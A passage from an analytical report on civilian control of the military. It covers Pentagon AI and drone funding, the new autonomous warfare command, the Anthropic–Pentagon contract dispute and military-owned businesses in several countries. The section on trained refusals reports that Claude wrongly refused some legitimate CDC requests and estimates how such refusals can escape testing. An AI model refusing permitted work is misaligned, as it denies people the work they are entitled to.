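Nearly all of the increase appears to depend on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass spending by simple majority, outside the yearly appropriations bills. The administration's reconciliation request includes $53.6 billion for drones. Senate appropriators added $3 billion for the group to the ordinary yearly bill, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The Pentagon argues that reconciliation makes large one-off investments easier. House appropriators called the approach "risky and uncoordinated". The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory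 Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* says that drone technology, among other things, needs steady yearly increases and can't rely on "one-time infusions of cash alone".

Appropriators have an interest in this dispute, because reconciliation lets other committees write the spending into law. Their argument is still good as far as monitoring is concerned. An office that must ask for money every year has to answer questions every year, and a committee that dislikes the answers can withhold the next instalment. The office has less reason to answer fully if it receives several years' money at once.

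The $55 billion request would be hard for any auditor to track. If one person could follow $25 million of spending, nine could have tracked the group's spending in 2026, but the request would take 2,200. The real number would be lower, because buying thousands of identical drones is easier to check than research, but it would still be far more than the Pentagon's shrunken oversight offices could supply.

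Congress may approve much less. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes a growing risk that the Pentagon will have to operate under a stopgap funding law for the whole year. That would leave the group with about $225 million unless Congress made an exception or the Pentagon found money elsewhere.

### A new command, with or without a law

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, which would join the 11 existing combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American forces in particular regions or for particular tasks. He said that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it" (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). The Pentagon had already begun to centralise its drone work. In July Hegseth created a portfolio manager for unmanned systems who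 reports directly to the department's leaders (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*).

Project Agincourt, the team preparing the command, grew out of that office. Its chief executive is Owen West, a civilian and former Marine who once traded energy at Goldman Sachs. His deputy is Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted man in the Navy SEALs. Both answer to Hegseth, so the executive branch has direct control over the project.

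The project has moved faster than Congress. The Army issued its own guidance the day after Hegseth's announcement, with plans for an Army Futures and Autonomous Systems Command and new autonomous units. On 30 November, West and Strasiser signed a memo that set 4 December as the date for sending implementation guidance to the forces and gave the team until 31 December to confer with Congress about the legal powers the command needs (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). If Congress does not legislate, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo.

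Sources disagree about how much the Pentagon can do without a new law. Vincent reports that Congress must pass a law to authorise a new combatant command. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, existing law lets the president create one and notify Congress within 60 days. The second view seems stronger for the command itself, since President Trump re-established Space Command in 2019 under that power. But Hegseth also wants the command to have its own budget and purchasing powers, like those of Special Operations Command, and these may well require legislation.

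The Senate committee's draft for 2027 would authorise a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with its own budget line and career fields, though with narrower purchasing powers than Hegseth proposed. The separate budget line would let members of Congress see in one place the spending they now have to piece together from the accounts of several services.

The draft would also let the command run operational tests. Soldiers who use drones every day may design more realistic tests than officials would. But the command will want its weapons in service quickly, and it would be judging them when the independent testing office is weaker than it was. Congress could let the command run the tests but require it to share the raw results with that office.

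### A change of majority

On 3 November 2026 Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress, and they will take over the committees on 3 January 2027. Greenberg Traurig reports that Adam Smith is in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee and Jack Reed its Senate counterpart. A chair decides which hearings to hold and can lead a committee to demand documents. According to Legal 500, Democrats have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon, including contracts and investments from the first two years of the Trump administration.

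In Feaver's terms, the new majority should make detection more likely, and punishment more likely to follow it, since Democrats have less reason to protect the administration. But officers who think the committees are looking for material to use against the president may tell them as little as possible, and members may prefer a quick scandal to months of questions about testing methods.

Congress will also lose people who know the subject. Don Bacon, the Republican who chairs the House subcommittee on cyber, information technologies and innovation, is retiring. At a 2025 hearing on the Pentagon's AI, he complained of "too little clarity in who is responsible for what". His successor will face the same problem, and will also have to work out what a new command and a reorganised AI office are responsible for.

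The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander for the Autonomous Warfare Command by 7 January, four days after the new Congress convenes. A four-star commander needs the Senate's consent, so senators could ask the nominee for a list of the command's systems, the test results for each and the name of the official who approved it, and could delay the vote until they had the answers. The steering committee's report on advanced AI is also due in January.

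New laws will be harder to pass because Trump could veto a bill that restored the testers' posts or required Responsible AI reports. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes, and by mid-November Democrats had won at least 255 and 55 seats, counting allied independents. They would have more leverage over the $53.6 billion, because once they hold both houses, Republicans could not pass it through reconciliation without Democratic votes. Democrats could offer some of the money in the yearly bill on condition that the Pentagon rehires its testers and gives Congress a full inventory of its AI.

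## Can a company limit what the armed forces do with its AI?

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed many military uses, including offensive cyber operations, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". The Pentagon accepted those two limits for about two years. It gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. A few months later it told Anthropic to drop the limits.

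### How the dispute unfolded

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute and separates undisputed facts from each side's claims. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for AI tools. The Pentagon wanted a contract permitting "all lawful uses" with no other restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

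Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the company's limits on military use of Claude in emails to Under Secretary Emil Michael. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He objected to mass surveillance partly because he thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" the Pentagon. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might endanger national security by compromising government systems. Alternatively, he might treat the company as essential and invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply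 Claude without the limits.

Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, which he accused of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

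### Why two courts disagreed

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures that month, and on 27 August she ruled for the company on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements and had given it no fair chance to respond.

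Her findings about procedure also matter for civilian control. The Pentagon's whole justification was an assessment in a four-page memo by Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. The Pentagon's own regulations assign that assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. The law also required Hegseth to tell committees of Congress which milder measures he had considered, but the six identical letters he sent them discussed none.

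The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September by two votes to one. The law before Judge Lin concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, but the appeals court was applying the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers manipulation by "any person". The majority held that the way a company trains a model can create a risk under the Act, even if the company means no harm and can't touch the model after delivery, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the Act also required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

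The courts also disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. Judge Lin pointed to Michael's complaint that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The appeals court thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term. The dates partly support the appeals court's view, because Hegseth threatened the designation two days before Amodei's public refusal, but newspapers had been covering the quarrel since January. Hegseth's ban on all business with military contractors, at least, looks more like punishment than caution, because it went much further than removing Claude from military systems required, and the government has since conceded that no statute authorised it.

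On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, saying the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later Morse predicted that the court would probably take the case, since it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The petition still appeared to be pending at the start of December.

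For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its contracts. Its contractors may generally use Claude for unrelated work, and Judge Lin's injunction still blocks the wider ban. The litigation is about what the government may do to a supplier that refuses its terms. Neither court decided whether the armed forces may use AI for the two disputed purposes.

### Contract terms, trained refusals and remote shut-offs

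Michael warned in a memo that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The company produced evidence that it couldn't, and the government dropped the claim. Once Anthropic has delivered a finished model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it can't change the model, turn it off or see what users ask.

Anthropic's two limits were therefore only promises in a contract. If an officer broke them, the company would have to hear about it from somebody else before it could sue or stop supplying new models, and the operation might be long over by then.

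A company can also train a limit into the model by rewarding it for declining certain requests. The model then tends to decline them wherever it runs, without anyone at the company stepping in. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention before Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the appeals court counted such refusals as evidence of risk, along with the possibility that Anthropic might supply an altered update.

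The Pentagon tests each new version of Claude before using it, but tests easily miss rare refusals. If a model wrongly refuses one request in 10,000, a test of 1,000 requests would find no refusals about nine times in ten. If the Pentagon's three million staff each made fifty requests a day, the same model would wrongly refuse 15,000 of them daily. The court's worry is reasonable, but it applies to every supplier, and the government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model.

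A company can shut a system off remotely only if it still controls the software or the machines that run it. Microsoft had that control over services it provided to the Israeli military. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, a military surveillance unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said Microsoft had examined its own business records and had not read the customer's data.

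Microsoft could limit what the unit did because its terms of service gave it grounds to act and it controlled the data centres the unit used. But it acted only after journalists had told it what to look for, and the Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data elsewhere before the cut-off. Israel's elected government had no say in the decision. People who think Microsoft was right to stop the surveillance could see a foreign company do the same to a military programme they support.

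An armed force that runs its models in government-owned data centres takes this power away from outside hosts, but it would still have to deal with contract terms and refusals trained into the models.

### What the June memorandum asks of suppliers

President Trump's memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, bars suppliers from disabling or altering a deployed system without the government's approval. This made little difference to Claude on the Pentagon's own systems, because Anthropic could not disable or alter it there. The rule matters more when the supplier hosts the service and can quickly replace the model. It would forbid an American supplier from disabling the Pentagon's services on its own decision, as Microsoft did with the Israeli unit's.

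A drawback of the rule is that a supplier must wait for permission to repair even a dangerous fault. This is probably acceptable if officials respond quickly. A commander may prefer a faulty system to none during an attack, and an official who answers to the president should make that choice.

A ban on altering deployed systems doesn't cover refusals that engineers trained into a model before delivery, and it doesn't oblige a company to sign another contract. The memorandum instructs government agencies, so its rules bind suppliers only once agencies put them into contracts. A later president could withdraw it. The executive gives the required approval, so Congress might never learn that a company had asked to switch something off.

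### The case against a company's veto

Voters can remove a president who misuses military AI, but not Anthropic's board. The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals court, argued that decisions about the conduct of war must stay with officials accountable to the president and the people. It also argued that a supplier able to withhold or alter a critical technology creates a danger even if it intends no sabotage. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", MeriTalk reported.

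Someone who approves of Anthropic's two limits can still accept the argument. Suppose Congress voted to defend an ally, but the company that supplied the army's planning software had terms forbidding its use in that war. The company's managers would be obstructing both Congress and the president. A new owner might also change the terms. If only three or four firms can build the best models, any terms they share would restrict the armed forces much as a law would, without anyone having voted for them.

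As an example of such a veto, Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. But if Michael's account is accurate, a general facing an attack might have had to call a private company for permission to use a weapon that the president had already approved.

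### The case for letting suppliers refuse

Anthropic can accept that officials make military decisions and still decline to sell its product for some military uses, just as an aircraft maker can refuse to certify its transport plane as a bomber without taking command of the air force. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Hegseth said there were many. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Judge Lin stressed that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes.

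Suppliers also know things that ministers need to hear. Amodei wrote that his proposals came from studying how Claude fails and did not question the Pentagon's operational expertise. If the government can ruin a company for such a warning, other companies will be slower to give one. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they stood, would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* says the government could use the appeals court's reading against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what it wants to do.

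A company's terms matter most where Congress has not legislated, because a contract that allows "any lawful use" adds no limits beyond the law. American agencies have bought records of people's movements from commercial data brokers without a warrant. Reading such records for millions of people used to take more analysts than any agency could hire. AI could remove that obstacle without a vote in Congress, and a supplier's contract might then be the only rule against reading the records on that scale.

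How a company's refusal affects civilian control depends largely on when it comes. If the company declines before delivery, officials can buy from someone else or ask Congress for a new law. But a company that can shut off a system during an operation, or insists that officials call it first, takes a decision away from them. Refusals trained into a model are easier to defend when the supplier discloses them and the Pentagon has time to test the model. These distinctions assume real competition, because a refusal by the only capable supplier is effectively a veto.

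Competition also makes company terms a poor safeguard for the public, because the Pentagon can avoid them by changing suppliers. Trump and Hegseth are civilians with a strong claim to overrule a company, but they speak only for the executive branch, and Congress had not voted for either of the disputed uses.

### Models the Pentagon could replace

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, which warned about companies controlling the choices put to a human operator, proposes designing military systems so that each model is a replaceable part and the state controls the rules for decisions. In a targeting system, for example, a model might estimate how likely a building is to be a weapons store. Separate state-owned software would hold the threshold for proposing a strike, the list of protected sites and the rank of the officer who must approve it.

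The Anthropic dispute would have been less serious if the Pentagon could have changed models quickly. It gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude, a long time to depend on a supplier it called a threat. If it could change models in a week, a supplier would gain little leverage by refusing, and the government would have less reason to compel or punish it. Written rules are also easier to inspect than a trained model, so a committee of Congress could ask to see any threshold in the rules and who had changed it.

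The state can't keep the whole decision in its own rules, because the model's estimates also contain judgements. Suppose the state sets the threshold at 90 per cent. The first supplier's model might put 300 buildings in a city above it, and a second supplier's model 500. Switching to the second supplier would then lengthen the list of proposed targets by two-thirds without any change to the state's rule. Somebody would have to find out which model was right, but the Pentagon has cut the staff of its independent testing office.

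Replaceable models also give more power to whoever writes the state's rules. If officers write them and only officers can read them, the armed forces gain independence from the supplier without any gain for elected officials. The design is worth having because it provides bargaining power and legible rules, but civilians would need a legal right to see and change those rules.

### What legislation would settle

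Congress could decide the two questions that Anthropic and the Pentagon argued over: whether the armed forces may use AI to analyse bought data about Americans in bulk, and when a weapon may attack people without a person's approval. Any limits it set would then restrict what "any lawful use" allows, whichever company supplied the model. If Congress expressly permitted one of these uses, a company that still objected could no longer claim to be filling a gap in the law.

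Congress could also settle how the government may treat a supplier that refuses. The appeals court was divided over whether the supply chain law requires malicious intent, and a one-sentence amendment could resolve that. Congress might let the Pentagon exclude a product that doesn't meet its needs, but reserve the security-risk label for suspected sabotage. It could write the ban on remote shut-offs into law, so that the ban outlasts this president, and require suppliers to disclose what they have trained their models to refuse.

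People would still argue about what a statute meant. Government lawyers would decide from day to day what counts as mass surveillance, often for classified systems that no outsider sees. A supplier that can't see its customers' requests has no way to report a breach, so Congress would need regular reports on how the Pentagon was using these systems.

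## Do armed forces with their own income escape civilian oversight?

Congress can insist on reports from the Pentagon partly because the Pentagon needs Congress to approve its funding every year. Many armed forces elsewhere have another source of money. Some own banks and cement works, some receive a fixed share of the revenue from an export, and some sell protection to mines. Such income or assets are an independent resource base if the armed forces obtain them without the legislature's yearly consent.

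Armed forces with their own income may be harder for civilians to control. *Taking Care of Their Own* (Prina 2017), a dissertation on armies in business, explains why older theories of civil–military relations would predict this. In those theories, the budget is "the most important source of civilian leverage over the military", and an army with its own companies depends less on the budget.

### How money could loosen control

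Having its own income can make an army less vulnerable to a threatened budget cut. Suppose parliament gives an army $10 billion a year and threatens to withhold $1 billion unless the generals disband a favourite unit. The army's companies also earn $600 million, which the generals normally spend on officers' housing. That is less than 6 per cent of the army's total income, but the generals could use it to replace 60 per cent of the withheld money. They would still lose the housing, so the threat has some force. Parliament could threaten a larger cut, but a country that needs defending can't stop paying its army altogether.

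Spending from the armed forces' own income is also hidden, because auditors usually follow money that a legislature has approved. Izadi (2022), in *State Security or Exploitation*, points out that the profits of military companies lie outside the defence budget and that senior officers spend them as they choose. In agency theory terms, this makes civilians less likely to detect shirking.

Generals can win allies among businessmen by awarding them contracts, and they can reward retired officers with jobs in military companies. But private owners may want to compete with those companies on more equal terms, and Carnegie Endowment's *The Military and Private Business Actors in the Global South* (2024) says this could bring big business into confrontation with the armed forces.

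Finally, officers whose army owns companies have a reason to oppose any government that threatens the profits, for example by taxing an army cement works that now pays no tax. Izadi warns that such armed forces may stay loyal only to leaders who guarantee their economic interests. Her example is Venezuela, where President Maduro gave officers control over industries and had, by the time she wrote, survived the opposition's efforts to unseat him. Military income strengthened Maduro's hold on the army and made it harder for any other civilian to govern, an arrangement Huntington would have called subjective control.

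### Pakistan's welfare foundations

In 1954 Pakistan's defence ministry started the Fauji Foundation to look after soldiers' welfare. It is now the largest of several foundations connected to the armed forces. These foundations own banks, insurance companies, fertiliser and cement works, bakeries, farms and schools, according to The Wire. The military analyst Ayesha Siddiqa described the system in *Military Inc.* (2007) and coined the word "Milbus" for it. She defined it as "military capital used for the personal benefit of military fraternity", according to a review of the book in *The Pakistan Development Review*.

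Siddiqa estimates that Pakistan's military has $10 billion in land and another $10 billion in private assets, according to Carnegie Endowment (2016), which adds that the military controls a third of the country's heavy manufacturing. These figures are old and nobody can check them properly. Siddiqa said at a launch event that normal accountability procedures do not apply to this capital (Wilson Center, *Book Launch -- Military Inc*).

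By Siddiqa's definition, the benefits go mainly to officers and veterans, so they would not help the army much if parliament refused to pay for fighter aircraft. The foundations' businesses may even take money from the armed forces. GSDRC, a British research service on development, summarises evidence that they survive in the market by using resources meant for the military. Pakistan is therefore weak evidence that an army's own income makes it independent of the budget, but it is a good example of officers having benefits to defend.

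Military-owned companies in Pakistan can also escape inspection. Transparency International's *Risk Areas* notes that the foundations that own them have charitable status. The Wire reports that only nine of the foundations' 96 projects appear on the lists of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates companies, though some of the others may be schools or farms that would not need to be listed. A clearer failure of oversight came in 2005, when the defence ministry refused parliament's call for an inquiry into the Fauji Foundation's sale of a sugar mill for less than it was worth.

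But in 2005 General Pervez Musharraf, who had taken power in a coup, was both Pakistan's president and the head of its army. A ministry under his rule could have refused parliament almost anything, even if the army had not owned a sugar mill. Investigators had more success with individuals under a civilian government. In 2016 the National Accountability Bureau, an anti-corruption agency, had two former army men arrested on suspicion of selling illegal certificates for plots in a military housing scheme.

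Pakistan's officers seized power in 1958, 1977 and 1999. The Fauji Foundation, a military-run business group, began only four years before the first coup, when officers owned too little for business interests to explain it. Those interests may have given officers more to lose in later disputes, but the immediate cause of the 1999 coup was Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif's attempt to replace Pervez Musharraf as army chief.

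### Egypt's military companies

Egypt's army entered the civilian economy in the early 1980s. It has since spread into steel, cement, cars, hotels, food, home appliances, information technology and the media, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2020). In a paper on Egypt and the International Monetary Fund, Sayigh counts about twenty of the army's companies as belonging to the Ministry of Military Production and another dozen or so to the Arab Organization for Industrialization, a state arms manufacturer. The rest belong to agencies of the defence ministry.

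Outsiders have guessed that Egypt's army controls as much as 40 per cent of the economy, but President Abdel-Fattah el-Sisi said in 2016 that the share was 2 per cent or less. Without published accounts, neither parliament nor anyone else outside the government can verify either figure.

Egypt's elected politicians cannot see the details of the army's ordinary spending, let alone those of its companies. Under the 2014 constitution, the defence budget appears in the state budget as a single figure, and a council that includes the senior commanders discusses the details. Even if the army sold its businesses, such as its hotels, parliament would still be unable to examine what it spends on pay and fuel. For the first two presidential terms, the constitution also required the top generals to approve the choice of defence minister.

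Mohamed Morsi, Egypt's first freely elected president, took office in June 2012, and the army removed him a year later amid huge protests against his rule. Fear for the army's businesses may have contributed, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Morsi had already offered the army much of the protection it could have wanted. The constitution his allies wrote in 2012 kept the defence budget away from parliament.

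The Egyptian army's largest economic gains came after the 2013 coup. In *Owners of the Republic* (2019), Yezid Sayigh describes a massive surge since 2013 in the public infrastructure and housing projects that the military manages. He concludes that the military "makes good engineers, but bad economists", meaning that it can build a road quickly but has been worse at judging whether the road is worth its price. Carnegie Endowment's *The Implications of Egypt’s Military Economy* (2020), which summarises his findings, expects a new ruling class of officers to emerge. In this case, the army's political power was at least as much a cause of its income as a result of it.

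### Myanmar's two conglomerates

Myanmar's army owned two conglomerates, Myanmar Economic Holdings Limited and the Myanmar Economic Corporation. In 2019 UN investigators traced 120 businesses that belonged to them and 27 more with close ties. The campaign group Global Witness (2019), which welcomed the findings, calls the revenue "huge" and stresses that it was off-budget. UN News' *Myanmar companies bankroll ‘brutal operations’ of military* reports that senior officers, including the commander-in-chief, owned and influenced the conglomerates.

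*The Economic Interests of the Myanmar Military* (2019), a report by the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar, followed an earlier finding that many of the army's abuses amounted to crimes against humanity. An annex lists donations that the army solicited from private companies in September 2017, while its troops were driving the Rohingya minority out of Rakhine State. A legislature could not have stopped these donations by refusing to fund the campaign.

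Aung San Suu Kyi's party won Myanmar's 2015 election, but its government could not appoint the ministers of defence, home affairs or border affairs because the 2008 constitution reserved those choices for the commander-in-chief. The constitution also gave officers a quarter of the seats in parliament and required more than three-quarters of the votes for important amendments, so the army could block them. The UN fact-finding mission did not expect the government to solve this alone. It proposed isolating the army financially and encouraging investors to deal with other companies, according to ReliefWeb's *UN Fact-Finding Mission exposes Myanmar military business ties* (2019).

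Myanmar's army seized power on 1 February 2021, three months after Aung San Suu Kyi's party had won another landslide. The army's companies probably made sanctions and the loss of foreign aid easier to bear. But the constitution had already put the army beyond civilian control, so even a government with full access to the companies' accounts could not have dismissed the commander-in-chief. After the coup, the army also needed its companies less, because it could collect the state's taxes and gas revenue.

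### Chile's copper money

From 1958, a Chilean law reserved part of the country's copper revenue for buying weapons. Under General Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship, the armed forces' share became 10 per cent of the export sales of Codelco, the state copper company. If Codelco exported $12 billion of copper, the armed forces received $1.2 billion, even if the company made no profit. If the world copper price doubled, their income also doubled, without anyone having decided that Chile needed more weapons.

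Elected governments could not reduce the copper payments to the military without repealing the law, whose text remained secret until 2016. A separate law stopped them from cutting the ordinary defence budget below its 1989 level in real terms. Ministers had to authorise purchases, however, so the generals could not spend the copper money as they wished.

Chile's government gained more control over its armed forces while rising copper prices were increasing the forces' own income. This counts against the view that such income frees an army from its government. In the 1990s the army was hard to control. Pinochet remained its commander until 1998, and it twice put on shows of force in Santiago while officials were investigating his family's finances. In 2005, during a boom in which the copper price nearly quadrupled between 2003 and 2006, a constitutional reform gave the president the power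 to dismiss the commanders of the armed forces and abolished the seats for appointed senators.

Chile's copper boom is unusually informative because the price depended mostly on demand from abroad, especially China, so the armed forces' income rose for reasons unrelated to their political strength. Civilian authority grew despite this large and sudden increase in military income. However, Chile is only one country, and Pinochet's disgrace over his secret foreign bank accounts helped the reformers.

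Chile's presidents could dismiss a general years before its legislators could follow his spending. In 2015 journalists exposed a fraud in which army officers and suppliers had used false invoices to steal from the copper fund. Saideman and his colleagues also found weak oversight of the money when they interviewed Chilean legislators.

Congress repealed the levy in 2019, and the armed forces accepted the change without a revolt. Codelco's payments now go to the treasury while the government phases them out. The armed forces now plan their major purchases through a multi-year fund within the public finances.

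### China's order to leave business

The People's Liberation Army had run farms and factories since Mao's time. In the 1980s, when the party held down defence spending, it let the army expand into hotels, trading companies and many other businesses. According to GSDRC's summary, the army had thousands of enterprises by the 1990s, and their preferential access to resources and infrastructure made it harder to open up the economy. Some units used their privileges to smuggle cars and oil.

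In July 1998 Jiang Zemin, then leader of the Chinese Communist Party, ordered the armed forces to stop running businesses. They handed most of their companies to civilian authorities within months, although some units hid assets or transferred them to relatives. The party raised the defence budget, partly as compensation. The army kept some farms and hospitals and still rented out buildings. In 2016 Xi Jinping ordered it to end most of these paid services.

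The army obeyed an order to give up its thousands of companies. The party still appointed and promoted every senior officer, so a general who refused would have risked his career. The army also knew that it would receive more from the state budget. Neither condition held in Myanmar, where the government could not choose the commander-in-chief.

However, officers found other ways to make money. Gu Junshan, a general who had managed army property, received a suspended death sentence in 2015 for crimes that included bribery and embezzlement. Other commanders sold promotions. The army had lost a source of income, but some of its officers still became rich, and party leaders took years to discover or punish them.

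### Indonesia's unfinished takeover

Indonesia's defence budget did not cover the cost of what GSDRC's summary calls a "bloated security apparatus", so the military raised its own money. It owned companies through foundations and cooperatives, and local units sold security to mines and plantations. Part of this income paid for things the state should have bought, such as soldiers' housing. This gave civilians a reason to tolerate the businesses, because they would have had to replace the money if they closed them.

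A 2004 law banned soldiers from business and gave the government five years to take over the military's businesses. Commanders used that time to sell some of the more valuable companies, including an airline. In 2009, as the deadline passed, a presidential regulation provided for supervision instead of a full takeover and left in place the remaining 23 foundations and more than a thousand cooperatives, most of them small.

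The fall of President Suharto in 1998 led to much larger changes in Indonesia. The military lost its reserved seats in parliament in 2004, and there has been no coup. As in Chile, elected leaders gained authority over the military before they dealt with its independent income.

An elected parliament revised the law in March 2025 with the support of President Prabowo Subianto, a retired general who had won the 2024 election. The revision lets serving officers hold posts in more civilian agencies and raises retirement ages. It keeps the ban on soldiers doing business, which military lawyers had asked in 2024 to remove. The military's role in government therefore grew again without any new right to earn money.

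### What comparisons between countries show

Izadi collected data on when armed forces around the world first went into business. She found that they were more likely to do so when their institutional interests were at risk and when the government needed the military's support to stay in power. In her account, the businesses are a survival strategy for leaders and a source of profit for officers. Sri Lanka's army, for example, won the civil war in 2009 and then moved into hotels, restaurants and travel agencies with the government's encouragement. Izadi's findings explain why military businesses begin, but they don't show whether the businesses later reduce civilian control.

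Prina examined what happens after armed forces go into business. From interviews and published sources, he built a dataset of companies that armed forces control as institutions, excluding the private dealings of individual officers. He then used a statistical model to estimate the chance of a coup attempt in a given country and year, comparing countries with and without such companies from 1960 to 2010. The model accounted for factors including national income, military spending per soldier, the number of rival armed organisations, political unrest and the time since the last coup.

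In autocracies, the estimated chance of a coup attempt was 5.8 per cent a year without military companies and 1.4 per cent with them. If each year were independent, the chance of at least one attempt in a decade would be 45 per cent without companies and 13 per cent with them. In democracies, Prina's main model showed no clear effect. The apparent reduction in risk also shrank as national income rose, and vanished at about $30,000 a head.

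Armies with their own companies tried to seize power less often, which seems to contradict the resource-base hypothesis. But the absence of a coup is weak evidence of civilian control, because a general who already chooses the defence minister and keeps his accounts secret has little reason to stage one. Prina himself warns that such companies may prolong authoritarian rule or lead to corruption.

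The raw difference is also less striking than the model's estimates. Across all types of government, coup attempts occurred in 4.8 per cent of years without military companies and 3.0 per cent of years with them. Only 24 of the years with companies had a coup attempt, so a few mistakes in classifying secretive businesses could change the result noticeably.

Ordinary military spending might buy the same loyalty as letting the armed forces own businesses. Prina notes that higher spending per soldier was associated with fewer coup attempts across the whole sample, to roughly the same extent. The link was not statistically clear within democracies or autocracies taken separately, so he can't show that a pay rise would work as well as a military-owned business. A government that believes a pay rise would work as well should prefer it, because auditors can track the money.

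Three popular uprisings give another reason to doubt that business income alone determines an army's loyalty. Soliman's *‘Defection-Proofed’ Militaries and Authoritarian Regime Survival* compares the armies of China in 1989, Indonesia in 1998 and Egypt in 2011, all of which ran businesses with their rulers' permission. China's army fired on the protesters, while Indonesia's commanders let Suharto fall and Egypt's generals pushed out President Hosni Mubarak. Soliman looks for an explanation in the size and type of each army's income.

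### Did the income or the power come first?

Strong armies may gain businesses because they already escape civilian control. Izadi's findings suggest this, since a government that depends on its army for survival cannot easily refuse it a bank. In Myanmar, the army founded both conglomerates while it ruled the country. Pinochet set the terms of Chile's copper levy while he was dictator. Turkey's military pension fund, which grew into one of the country's largest industrial groups, began in 1961, the year after a coup. The Carnegie Endowment traces the economic power of both the Turkish and the Egyptian military to the way their states were formed. If political strength produces both the income and the disobedience, taking away the income might do little to increase civilian control.

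*When do militaries undermine democratization*, Sharan Grewal's Brookings summary of his book on the Arab Spring, supports this view. Grewal drew on 140 interviews in Egypt and 140 in Tunisia, then checked the pattern against global data. He found that historically powerful militaries, such as Egypt's, were more likely to carry out repression and coups while a country was becoming democratic.

Tunisia's army was far weaker and had no comparable business empire. It supported the transition at first, but in 2021 it helped President Kais Saied suspend parliament and rule by decree. The army's dependence on the state budget had ensured its obedience to the elected president, but did not protect the elected legislature from him.

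Prina accepts that causation may run the other way, because leaders who fear a coup may give companies to the military. He argues that this would make the companies look less effective at preventing coups than they are, since they would be most common where coups were already likely. This reasoning works if frightened leaders create the companies, but not if officers obtain them because they dominate the government. Dominant officers rarely need a coup, so the companies would appear to prevent coups that were unlikely anyway. In Prina's data, about 72 per cent of the years with military companies fell in the group with lower coup risk, the opposite of what he expected. The companies may already have lowered the risk, or the officers may already have been content.

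He also compared each country with itself over time, to remove the effect of lasting differences between countries, such as a long tradition of military rule. The link between companies and fewer coup attempts remained. But this method can't remove the effect of something else that changed when the officers got companies. For instance, a new ruler who came from the army might both give officers companies and be someone they didn't want to overthrow.

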